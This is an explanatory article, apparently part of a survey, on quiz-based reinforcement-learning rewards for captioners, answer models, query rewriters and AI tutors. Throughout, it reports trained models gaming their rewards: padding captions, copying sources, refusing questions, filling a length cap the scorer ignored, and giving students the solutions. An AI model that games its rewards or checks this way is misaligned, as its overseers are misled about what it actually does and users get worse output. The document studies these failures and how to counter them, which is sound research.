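Raising the upper limit from two to three made captions about 50% longer. It raised the CaptionQA score by 0.6 points and lowered the CapArena score by 44. The CapArena figures are noisy, since apparently the same captioner scores −12.0 in one of the paper's comparisons and −19.0 in another, but a drop of 44 points is too large to dismiss. Without a lower limit, captions shrank to less than two-thirds of their original length, presumably because shorter captions contain fewer mistakes.

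CapRL's captioner scored 82.6 on CaptionQA with an average caption length of 403. BalCapRL's longest captions were nearly as long but scored about 7 points less, so CapRL's advantage can't come from length alone. Quiz training seems to have taught the captioner which details to add.

### Paying for true statements

The obvious remedy for invented details is a precision term, which rewards the policy for the share of its statements that are true. *CCCaption* adds such a term to a quiz reward. It breaks the caption into at most five claims, has a model check each against the image, and combines the average result of these checks with the quiz score.

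The two parts of the reward did conflict. On images from OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures, training with the correctness part alone lowered quiz accuracy from 50.2 to 40.5 percent. Training with both parts raised it to 55.3 and also raised the correctness score from 82.3 to 83.1. Oddly, training with the quiz part alone also lowered quiz accuracy, to 47.9, so these differences may reflect variation between runs as much as the effects of the rewards.

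The weighting is also puzzling, because the paper's formula gives the quiz a weight of 0.05 and correctness 0.95, but the stated reason, that hallucinations are rare, would make more sense for a low weight on correctness. A more serious weakness is that Qwen3-VL-2B checks the claims, and the policy started as the same model. Mistakes that come from how this model processes images will often pass the check. Across nine datasets, correctness improved by only 0.4 points over the starting model.

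Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, used a much stronger checker, with 235 billion parameters, and no quiz. Their reward, called CuRe, splits a caption into claims of different types, such as actions or objects, and checks each one against the video. It then matches the supported claims to those in a reference caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Let $C$ be the number of claims of one type, $S$ the number that the video supports, $M$ the number that also match the reference, and $K$ the number of claims in the reference. Then

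$$\text{precision} = \frac{M + \tfrac{1}{2}(S-M)}{C}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M + \tfrac{1}{2}E}{K + \tfrac{1}{2}E},$$

where $E$ is the smaller of $S-M$ and $K-M$. True details that the reference omits earn half credit, and $E$ limits how many of them can raise recall.

Suppose the reference has 10 claims and the caption has 12, of which 6 match, 4 are true extras and 2 are false. Precision and recall are both 0.67. If the policy adds 20 more true but trivial details, precision falls to 0.56 and recall stays at 0.67. Without the limit, recall would rise to 0.82. Gao and colleagues found that captioners could exploit the unlimited version by adding correct but redundant details.

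After training with CuRe, precision on Dream-1K rose from 31.4 to 48.2 percent, while recall fell from 38.8 to 36.3 percent. These figures aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, who used different references and scoring. On VCapsBench, which uses human-checked questions, the share of answers that contradicted the video fell from 16.8 to 13.8 percent, and coverage rose from 77.5 to 78.6 percent. So a captioner can become more accurate without becoming less informative, at least when a very large model checks its claims. The training still rewards any false claim that the checking model judges plausible.

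Adding terms to a reward also creates a problem for standard GRPO, which adds the terms together before comparing captions within a group. A fluent caption with errors can then get the same total as an accurate but clumsy one. Ye and colleagues instead compared the captions on each term separately and then added the results. When they went back to the standard method, the CaptionQA score fell from 75.0 to 67.0, lower than before training.

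### Copying, empty sentences and refusals

When the source is a text, the policy can avoid errors more simply by copying from it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a question from a handful of retrieved passages. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that a checking model judged to be supported by the passages.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones, so the score rewards copying. Suppose the checker accepts 96 percent of copied sentences and 85 percent of the model's own. An answer that copies 40 percent of its sentences then has an expected score of 0.89. Copying every sentence raises this to 0.96 without making the model's own writing more reliable.

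The table shows the results of training. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Expected answers found | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
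| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a penalty for drift | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum with answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. Penalizing drift from the starting model kept copying steady, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Penalizing copying led the model to decline most questions. Every trained version received a higher reward than the original model, but its responses contained fewer of the expected answers.

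A coverage quiz would have detected much of this, since a refusal or a 14-word answer leaves most questions about the passages unanswered. But it wouldn't have discouraged copying, because a text that reproduces its whole source has perfect coverage and factual consistency. When a reward combines those two measures, only a penalty for length or copying can make the policy summarize.

Pham and colleagues' solution is to reward each sentence separately. A sentence is rewarded only if it is mostly not copied, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Averaged over five datasets, the share of the model's own sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7 to 2.9 percent, and answers grew slightly longer. For a smaller Llama model,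 human annotators found 33.2 percent of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after.

This reward's copying test detects runs of at least five identical words, so a close paraphrase passes. Even so, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than before training in most settings. The reward also gives no credit for refusing to answer, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

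### Caps, penalties and density

A hard cap is the simplest way to control length, but policies can learn to fill it. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a short-video platform, with a cap of 30 tokens. The reward came from the platform's relevance model, not a quiz. During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them hit the cap, while the reward kept improving.

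The policy learned to add phrases naming several things the user might want, which raised the relevance scores of videos that users had clicked on. Its rewrites could also run past 30 tokens without losing reward, because the relevance model read only the first 30. Both problems could occur when a quiz is used to score captions. A caption that calls a frisbee "red or orange" lets the reader pick "red" if orange isn't among the options, and a caption that breaks off in mid-sentence still gets the points for everything before the break.

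Wen and colleagues fixed the problem with a very small penalty. They multiplied the reward by $(25/L)^{0.05}$ for rewrites longer than 25 tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the rewrite hit the cap. A rewrite that hit the 30-token cap lost less than 3 percent of its reward. Yet in a test on the same week of data, the penalty cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share hitting the cap from 82 to 38 percent, and relevance improved slightly. A small penalty can have such a large effect because training depends on how outputs rank against each other, and the competing rewrites often had similar rewards. The same should be true of captions in a GRPO group. If the penalty is too large, as in the earlier algebra, the policy starts dropping facts.

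Evaluators can also put a price on length when they report a score. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Poster*, tested systems that turn scientific papers into conference posters. For each of 100 papers, a model wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, half about details and half about the broader meaning. Six models that accept images then answered from the poster alone. The adjusted score is

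$$s_{\text{adj}} = s\left(1 + \frac{1}{\max(1,\, L/W)}\right),$$

where $s$ is the percentage of correct answers, $L$ the length of the poster's text and $W$ the median length of posters by the papers' own authors. A text no longer than $W$ has its score doubled. At twice that length the multiplier is 1.5, and it approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

Adjusting for length reverses the ranking of the full papers and the authors' posters. The papers' score rises from 66.1 to 71.5, while the posters' score rises from 59.2 to 111.8. Pang and colleagues say the authors' posters do best once length counts, but in their results, posters from their own system running on GPT-4o have a higher adjusted score of 116.1.

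*From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control* (2026) still uses this formula, with $W$ fixed at 1,335.5, evidently in tokens. At this value, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers the multiplier from 2 to 1.67, whereas CapRL++'s length term does not penalize that increase. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens lowers the multiplier only from 1.13 to 1.07, so the formula does little to discourage lengthening a text that is already very long.

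Because the formula multiplies the whole score, it also doubles the points readers would earn without the poster. If they could answer 36 percent of the questions from prior knowledge or by guessing, a blank poster would score 72, slightly more than the full paper. Subtracting closed-book accuracy before adjusting for length would fix that. As a training reward, the formula would also give no benefit for shortening a poster already below the median length. Facts moved from text into figures would not count toward length, though a poster's designer may want that.

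### When length is a fault

A long caption has little downside if it is used only to train a model. Yang and colleagues used their image captioner to describe 5 million images and trained other models on the captions. Increasing the number of captions from 1 million to 5 million raised one model's average over 12 benchmarks from 59.7 to 62.0. Gao and colleagues replaced the captions in three video datasets with captions from CuRe and improved 25 of 27 results. But neither team compared long and short captions of equal accuracy, so it is unclear how much the length itself helped.

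Errors may matter more than length in this use. With ten statements per caption and the HAT error rate, 5 million captions would contain nearly 10 million false statements. The benchmark scores rose anyway, so the errors didn't outweigh the benefit on those tests, but a model could have learned some of the false statements.

For a busy person, the main drawback of a longer text is the time it takes to read. The papers in Pang and colleagues' collection average about 12,200 words and the authors' posters about 770. At 240 words a minute, a paper takes about 50 minutes to read and a poster about three, for a difference of 7 points on the quiz. The longer text didn't always help the models. On questions about details, the open-source readers scored 51.5 with the full paper and 51.8 with the poster, while the stronger proprietary ones scored 83.0 and 58.1.

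People can also stop reading early, so a long text that begins with the main points may serve them better than a shorter one that leaves them until late. Ordinary quizzes don't measure this because the reader always gets the whole text. A designer could give the reader the first 50 words, then the first 100, and so on, and average the scores. Early facts would then count toward more of the scores, and padding at the start would lower the average. The questions would still have to give more weight to the main points, or the policy would put the easiest answers first.

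## Training runs in which the reader is a student

CapRL's captioner can't simply write down the answers, because it never sees the questions. But a model that explains a math problem does see the question, because its reader has to solve the same problem. If the model is rewarded when the reader answers correctly, the easiest text to write is the answer. This is answer disclosure, in which a text gives the reader the answer without the reasoning or knowledge behind it. A length penalty encourages answer disclosure, because stating an answer usually takes fewer words than explaining it.

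### Separating help from disclosure

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied models that answer a question and explain their answer. They judged an explanation by whether it helps another language model, called the simulator, predict what the first model answered.

The simulator makes three predictions for each example: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example goes into a disclosing group, and otherwise into a non-disclosing group. For instance, one question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" as the options. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" reveals the model's choice by itself.

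Within each group, the gain is the simulator's accuracy with both the question and the explanation, minus its closed-book accuracy, which here means its accuracy with the question alone. The final score is the plain average of the two gains, however many examples each group contains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain}_{\text{disclosing}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-disclosing}}).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and 900 of the explanations disclose the answer.

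| Group | Examples | Correct with question only | Correct with both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing | 900 | 540 (60%) | 882 (98%) | 38 points |
| Non-disclosing | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 932 (93.2%) | 33.2 points |

The raw gain is 33.2 points, but the adjusted score is (38 − 10)/2 = 14. Explanations that don't disclose the answer mislead the simulator more often than they help it, but they are so few that they barely affect the raw gain.

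Real explanations can also look much better before the adjustment. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator correctly predicted 99.97 percent of one model's answers when given that model's explanations. The adjusted score was only 4.3, about the same as for human explanations.

The adjustment doesn't treat disclosure as a fault in itself. A good reason often implies its conclusion, and Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations disclose the answer about 85 percent of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97 percent on SNLI. But the equal weighting makes the score depend heavily on whichever group is small. In the worked example, each non-disclosing explanation counts nine times as much as each disclosing one.

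A policy could raise the adjusted score just by disclosing more answers, which would be a serious weakness in a reward. Suppose the policy rewrites only the 50 non-disclosing explanations that led to wrong predictions, so that they disclose the answer too. If accuracy with the question alone stays at 60 percent in both groups, the non-disclosing gain becomes 40 points and the adjusted score rises from 14 to 39.

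For training, Hase and colleagues used a different reward that charges for disclosure directly:

$$r = \alpha\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, explanation}) - (1-\alpha)\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

An explanation containing only the answer makes both probabilities close to 1, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it receives almost no reward. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable. The adjusted score rose for models that wrote their explanations without seeing their own answers and fell for models that saw them. A second optimization method reduced one model's disclosure on the commonsense questions from 86 to 75 percent, but only one of its four changes to adjusted scores was statistically significant.

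Human raters may not catch the problem either. Crowd workers tended to give higher ratings to explanations that disclosed the answer, and their ratings had little relation to how much an explanation helped the simulator.

### A tutor with a penalty for giving solutions away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a frozen model that could solve each of the math problems between 1 and 60 percent of the time by itself. Tutor and student exchange up to 16 messages. The student then attempts the same problem several times, with the conversation still in view. The reward is

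$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda J,$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct attempts, and $J$ is 1 if the judge model rejects the conversation in any of its checks and 0 otherwise. The checks look for disclosed solutions and unhelpful tutoring.

Disclosure increases the expected reward when $g > \lambda d$, where $g$ is the resulting increase in the student's success rate and $d$ is the increase in the chance of rejection. Suppose the student would succeed 50 percent of the time with good hints and 100 percent of the time with disclosure. With $\lambda = 0.5$, disclosure earns more reward unless the judge catches it every time, but with $\lambda = 1.5$, it earns more only if the judge catches it less than a third of the time.

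The table shows the results on 500 new problems, with a different model judging disclosure.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
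| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution nine times in ten. With the smallest penalty, it did so far less often, and the student's gain fell by only 5.3 points. Larger penalties generally lowered both the disclosure rate and the student's gain, but not steadily. The tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ did better on both measures than the one trained with $\lambda = 1.0$, so differences between neighboring rows may be mostly noise.

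With $\lambda = 1.5$, the tutor gave away far fewer solutions than the untrained model and still helped the student more, so disclosure can't be the whole explanation for the tutors' success. But some of that help may have come from disclosing solutions in small pieces. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with a low penalty would state parts of the answer or ask questions such as "2+3=?", which leave the student almost nothing to work out.

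They also trained a version without the reward for solving the problem. It gave away only 3.4 percent of solutions, but the student's success rate rose by just 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor, so a judge can discourage disclosure without making the tutor useful. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on a judge's scores for eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support. A separate judge's score for avoiding disclosure rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100. This is a large improvement in the tutor's manner, but the score doesn't measure whether a student can do more afterwards.

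### Teachers that start with the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), at Sakana AI, wanted a teacher model to write explanations for training other models. They made disclosure even easier by giving the teacher the full solution. The teacher doesn't have to solve hard problems itself, only to write the reasoning that connects each problem to its solution.

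Access to the answer doesn't by itself make a model disclose it. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) audited the replies of several teacher models and found disclosed information in no more than 5 percent of them, even when the teachers had the full solution. At 5 percent per reply, about a third of conversations with eight independent replies would include a disclosure. That share is still far below the 89.5 percent of conversations in which the tutor trained without a penalty gave away the solution.

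Cetin and colleagues use a smoother reward than a count of right answers. A student model reads the problem and the explanation, and they record the probability $p_t$ that it gives to each token of the correct solution. The reward can therefore rise even while the student still gets the problem wrong. To discourage disclosure, they also compare two sets of predictions for each token of the explanation. The teacher makes its predictions with the solution in view, and the student makes its own with only the problem and the explanation so far. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_t$, which is zero when the predictions match. With the weights they chose, the reward is

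$$R = \big[\operatorname{avg}(\log p_t) + 0.01\min(\log p_t)\big] - 3\,\big[\operatorname{avg}(D_t) + 0.01\max(D_t)\big].$$

Suppose an explanation opens with the answer. The teacher has seen the solution and gives the answer token a probability of 0.99, while the student gives it 0.01. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is about 4.5. If the same token comes at the end of a derivation, the student might give it a probability of 0.9, and the divergence falls to about 0.07. The teacher can therefore state the answer with little divergence once the derivation has led the student to expect it.

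The maximum matters because an average dilutes a sudden jump. In an explanation of 1,000 tokens, one token with a divergence of 4.5 adds only 0.0045 to the average, but the maximum term adds 0.045. Without the minimum and maximum terms, the teacher learned to write much longer explanations full of repetition, in which the few difficult steps counted for less.

#### Results for the students

In the most informative test, run after the teacher had been trained, Cetin and colleagues trained new students on its explanations and then tested them on other problems without explanations. For comparison, they trained other students on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for students with 7 billion parameters. AIME and MATH are sets of competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

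| Material used to train the student | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Edited DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Explanations, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Explanations, no divergence penalty | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Explanations, no minimum or maximum terms | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

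Without the divergence penalty, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. Copying raised its reward because language models readily repeat text they have just read. But students trained on the copies scored 5 points lower than students with no such training. This is the clearest evidence here that a student's success with the text in view can be a poor measure of what the text teaches. The copied solutions often included some working as well as the final answer, but the students apparently needed more of the reasoning.

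The advantage over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is less certain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 20.0 and 23.3 percent is one problem. Most of the difference in the average comes from GPQA. A student with 32 billion parameters also did slightly better with the small teacher's explanations, averaging 73.2 compared with 71.5.

Reinforcement learning produced only part of the improvement. Before it began, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per problem and ranked them with the reward. Training a student on the top-ranked ones gave 90 percent of the gain from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which would put the student's average at about 46. Reinforcement learning then added perhaps 3 or 4 points. The ranking experiment is good evidence for the reward itself, since students generally did better when trained on higher-ranked explanations.

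*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) rewards a model for rewriting a teacher's reasoning so that it fits what the student would predict, and gives no reward if the result contains a failed step.

### Blocking answers and changing the test

Two projects from October 2026 handle disclosure of the answer differently. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still tests the student on the problem just discussed, with the conversation in view. But a checking model first reads each of the teacher's messages and blocks any that state the final answer. The student never sees the blocked messages, so they can't improve its result.

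The simulated students also differ in the help they accept. For example, one accepts explanations of the current subgoal, and another accepts comparisons of two approaches. A second check blocks messages of the wrong kind and returns a scripted complaint, which the teacher can use to learn what help the student accepts. Averaged over seven types of student, the success rate was 36 percent without a teacher, 48.6 percent with the untrained teacher and 69.0 percent with the trained one.

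Part of this gain probably comes from getting more messages past the checks, but learning to adapt also seems to have improved the teaching itself. A student that accepted any kind of help solved 76.2 percent of the problems after lessons from the adaptive teacher, compared with 63.1 percent after lessons from a teacher trained only on students like it.

In a separate comparison, 96 high-school teachers preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's in 79.6 percent of judgments, excluding ties. Each conversation ended with an explicit request for a certain kind of help, so the result partly measures how well the model follows requests.

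The check blocks final answers but allows intermediate calculations and partial solutions, so a teacher could do everything except the last step. Xu and colleagues chose this rule to avoid rejecting legitimate worked steps. They also found that penalizing blocked messages made the teacher's replies worse on an independent tutoring benchmark. Those penalties covered messages of the wrong kind as well as disclosed answers, so the experiment doesn't show that penalizing disclosure alone would make the replies worse.

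In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) have their tutor, Eduardo, discuss one problem with the student, then test the student on a variant with different numbers or a different story. During the test, the student can see its own messages, but "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. The reward is the student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 40 to 70 percent gives a reward of 0.5. If a judge finds that the tutor made a factual error or gave away a solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead.

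This test removes the direct benefit of giving away the solution, but the tutor still sometimes did so. In a comparison with 4-billion-parameter tutors, the full method produced a gain of 0.25, and the tutor gave away the solution in 31 percent of conversations. Without the judge's checks, the gain was 0.23, and the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations. The student can copy a solution into its own messages, where it remains visible during the test. A worked solution to a nearly identical problem helps a language model, whether or not the model worked it out itself.

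Reward alone therefore couldn't distinguish between the two ways of tutoring. Macina and colleagues conclude that the penalty is still necessary, because training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward. They ran each version only once, but the difference in disclosure is large. The changed test seems to help in other ways. When they tested the student on the original problem instead, a separate scoring model rated the tutor's replies above human teachers' replies 56 percent of the time, down from 78 percent with the full method.

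Disclosure rates from different projects are hard to compare. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29.3 percent of conversations, whereas Macina and colleagues report 93 percent for the same model. The prompts and judges differed, and the later project also counted cases in which the tutor left only trivial work. It probably also counted some complete worked examples, which may teach the student something because they give the reasoning as well as the answer.

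### What would count as teaching

The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) ranks evidence about tutors in four levels, from lowest to highest: ratings of single replies, changes in what students do, human learning, and transfer to new tasks. The rewards in these projects mostly measure what a student does immediately after reading.

| Training run | Problem used for the reward | What the student sees during the test | Measure against disclosure |
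|---|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | The same one | The whole conversation | Penalty if a judge objects |
| Cetin and colleagues | The same one | The explanation | Penalty for steps the student wouldn't expect |
| Xu and colleagues | The same one | Accepted messages and its own replies | Block on final answers |
| Macina and colleagues | A close variant | Only its own messages | Penalty if a judge objects |

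Teaching should enable the student to solve new problems later, without the text in view. The student can't reuse an old answer on a new problem, though it may still solve a close variant by copying the method and changing the numbers. Problems that need the same idea in an unfamiliar setting would be a stronger test. The student should lose access to both the text and any notes it copied from the teacher, so that it can't look up what it was supposed to learn.

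Cetin and colleagues' final test comes closest to the standard, because the students had to solve new problems using only what they had learned in training. The reward didn't require this, so the divergence penalty was essential. Eduardo's test builds more of the standard into the reward, but the student is a frozen model that keeps nothing once its notes are gone.

Delaying the test matters little for a frozen student, because its notes don't fade. If the student learns through training, evaluators could train it on unrelated material between the lesson and the test. They would also need a comparison student that practiced for as long with only the solutions, because practice alone can help. Macina and colleagues suspect that much of their student's gain came from its own attempts, since even tutors that nearly always gave away the solution produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14.

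The choice of simulated student also matters. *StudentSim* (2026) rewards a chess tutor based on the move a simulated student chooses after reading the tutor's guidance. Competitive players rated a tutor trained with a purpose-built student model higher than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the reward still depends on a move in the position being discussed, so a tutor could score well by simply naming a good move.

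Rewards based on one problem at a time can also discourage good teaching. Training raised the share of the largest Eduardo model's moves that asked the student to justify its reasoning from 9.0 to 21.8 percent, but the model stopped assigning independent work. Teachers normally give less help as a student improves, and the benefit appears over later problems, which this reward doesn't measure. To include that benefit, the tutor could teach a series of problems and be rewarded only for the student's success on the last few, which the student would have to solve alone.

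## Tests with new questions, new readers and people

A text that scores well on one set of questions may score badly on another. Held-out questions test for this because they are about the same source but were not used in training or to produce the text.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, used such questions to study compaction, in which an application shortens the text that a language model carries from one step to the next. The application usually has the current question when it deletes material, but the model must also answer later questions from what is left.

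The study took 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading test. It treated one question per paragraph as known and the rest, about ten on average, as hidden. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna ranked the sentences by how likely they were to be needed to answer the known question, and the researchers kept the top-ranked sentences, up to 25 percent of the paragraph's tokens. For comparison, they also made versions from random sentences of the same total length. The same model then read each shortened text and judged whether candidate answers were correct. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

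| Text kept | Known question | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Sentences chosen for the known question | 78.7 | 67.9 |
| Single words, chosen without any question | 80.9 | 80.7 |

The model scored about 88 percent with the full paragraphs, and rejecting every candidate answer would score 55.6 percent. Choosing sentences for the known question raised the score on that question by 11.4 points but did not detectably raise it on the others.

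One of the paragraphs is about the poet Pushkin. The known question asks whether he was a published and recognized author, so the method kept the first two of seven sentences. A hidden question asks what happened to him in 1820, when the government moved him out of the capital. The method had deleted both sentences needed to answer it, and the probability the model gave the correct answer fell from 0.99 to 0.00.

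Average accuracy on the hidden questions stayed flat because gains on some offset losses on others. About a third of these questions relied on some of the same sentences as the known question, and accuracy on them rose by 4.3 points. On the rest it fell by 2.9 points, because the method kept less of their evidence than random deletion would have. Hidden questions can therefore make a narrow text look good if they ask about the same facts as the known ones.

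This experiment selected sentences for one known question and involved no reinforcement learning. CapRL's policy never sees the questions and can adapt only to the kinds that tend to come up. For CapRL, the equivalent of a hidden question is therefore a different kind of question, preferably from a different question writer. If all the questions are about colors, holding some of them back won't reveal that the captions leave out everything else.

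The experiment also included written summaries, which are closer to what a policy produces. Two models summarized each paragraph within the same token limit. When they wrote for the known question, the reader answered it correctly 88.5 and 89.2 percent of the time, about as often as with the full paragraph. On hidden questions, one model's summaries for the known question did 2.9 points worse than random deletion, and the other's did about the same. Summaries written without a question beat random deletion on hidden questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points.

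Preparing for one question sometimes helps with others. On a set of clinical-trial articles, selecting sentences for one claim raised accuracy by 9.8 points even on claims that shared no evidence with it. Yao and colleagues had predicted no gain on those claims. The selected sentences included 46 percent of those claims' evidence, compared with 25 percent for random deletion, probably because claims about the same trial tend to concern similar results.

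Held-out questions also need a closed-book test. On four-option questions about long conversations, gpt-6-luna scored 81.4 percent with an empty memory, which left little room for any method to show a benefit.

### Text that only a machine would want

The best method in the table, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual words without access to any question. On the hidden questions with marked evidence, it beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points and the two sets of general summaries by 4.5 and 1.3 points.

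It does this mainly by dropping words such as "the" and "to", which leaves room for more names, dates and verbs. "He went to the Caucasus and to the Crimea" might become "went Caucasus Crimea". The shortened texts kept 48 percent of the content words in the relevant evidence, while random sentences kept 26 percent. This difference explains part of the advantage, which shrinks to 7.3 points after adjustment for that share.

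Few people would want to read a page of such fragments, although the study didn't test people. A second model, qwen3.8-flash, also did well with them, scoring 81.3 percent on the hidden questions. A text can therefore help two unrelated models answer questions even when it is barely readable.

A quiz reward that penalizes every token would encourage this style, since "the" adds as much to the penalty as a short name and rarely helps the reader answer a question. CapRL++'s length term is too lenient to have this effect. With a stricter penalty, training would need another incentive for full sentences, such as a fluency score or a penalty for drifting from the policy's original style.

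Fragments aren't always best, even for machines. In records of customer-service agents, the answers to the later questions were exact order numbers and other identifiers. Sentence selection beat random deletion by 22.3 points on these records, while word deletion had no detectable advantage.

### Correct answers that the text doesn't support

On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, the reader labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" after reading the shortened document. The researchers scored the same answers in two ways. They first compared each answer with the label for the full document. They then compared it with the label that fit the remaining text, which was "not enough info" if all the evidence was gone.

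Selecting sentences for one known claim raised the first score on hidden claims from 37.1 percent with random deletion to 62.2 percent. The second score, which measures how well the answers matched the remaining text, was 83.3 percent with selection and 84.3 percent with random deletion, so selection produced no detectable gain.

Selection did preserve some extra evidence. In a version with equal token limits, it kept 59 percent of the words in the hidden claims' evidence, compared with 26 percent for random deletion. Some of the extra correct labels must have come from that evidence. But the first score also counts a correct label as right when the reader could no longer justify it from the text, and counts the answer as wrong when the reader says that the evidence is missing. A quiz reward has the same two flaws if its answer key comes only from the full source.

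When word deletion left no more than a fifth of the content words in a true claim's evidence, the reader still called the claim supported 56 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent after random sentence deletion. A few surviving names may be enough for the model to recall a fact from its training or to make the claim seem plausible.

A quiz where the correct answer is often "no" can also give a nearly useless text a respectable score. In another test, the reader only had to say whether the text supported each claim. With all the marked evidence removed, it still got 45 percent of the claims right. It was right about 98 percent of the false claims, because "not supported" was the correct answer with or without the evidence, but only 21 percent of the true ones.

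### Practiced exams and new ones

Schools have long had this problem. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a US school district that had replaced one standardized test with another. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave students the old test again, scores on it had also fallen by about half a year. Students did better on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for, so the first drop can't be explained only by the new test being harder or covering different topics.

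Koretz and Sheila Barron later compared Kentucky's state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which schools had little reason to prepare for. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state test and about 0.2 on the national one. Students had probably learned some mathematics, but the state test exaggerated their improvement by a factor of about three.

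Evaluators could make a similar comparison for quiz-trained texts by dividing the gain on an independent quiz by the gain on the training quiz, with both expressed in standard deviations. A ratio near 1 would suggest that most of the improvement carries over, and a ratio near 0 would suggest that the policy had learned only the training quiz. In LineupRL, the equivalent ratio would be negative for most of the other tests because the captions got worse on them.

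The independent quiz shouldn't just be harder, because scores on a hard quiz can rise only a little even if the texts have improved a lot. Giving both quizzes before and after training, as the Kentucky comparison did with its tests, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Changing the reader

A text may also suit the model that scored it during training. Comparing that model's gain with a new reader's requires a correction, because a better-informed reader gains less even if the text isn't tuned to the original one. In the earlier algebra, the score rises by $a-b$ times the increase in coverage. If training raises coverage by 20 percentage points, a reader with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.25$ gains 14 points, while one with the same $a$ and $b=0.60$ gains 7. Dividing each gain by that reader's $a-b$ gives 20 points in both cases. If the new reader's gain is still clearly smaller after this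 correction, the text may have become tuned to the old reader.

Rankings of whole systems seem to change fairly little when the reader changes. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) had Gemini and Qwen3-32B answer questions from the same memories, stored by six systems. The best system scored 88.4 with Gemini and 72.8 with Qwen, while the worst scored 41.5 with both. Only two systems changed places, and they had been nearly tied.

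Readers agree less about individual texts. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) repeated 275 matched comparisons with a second reader and found that the memories' average benefit was slightly larger than with the first, partly because the second reader did worse without them. But the readers' agreement on whether each memory helped, hurt or made no difference was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This disagreement matters for GRPO because it compares individual texts.

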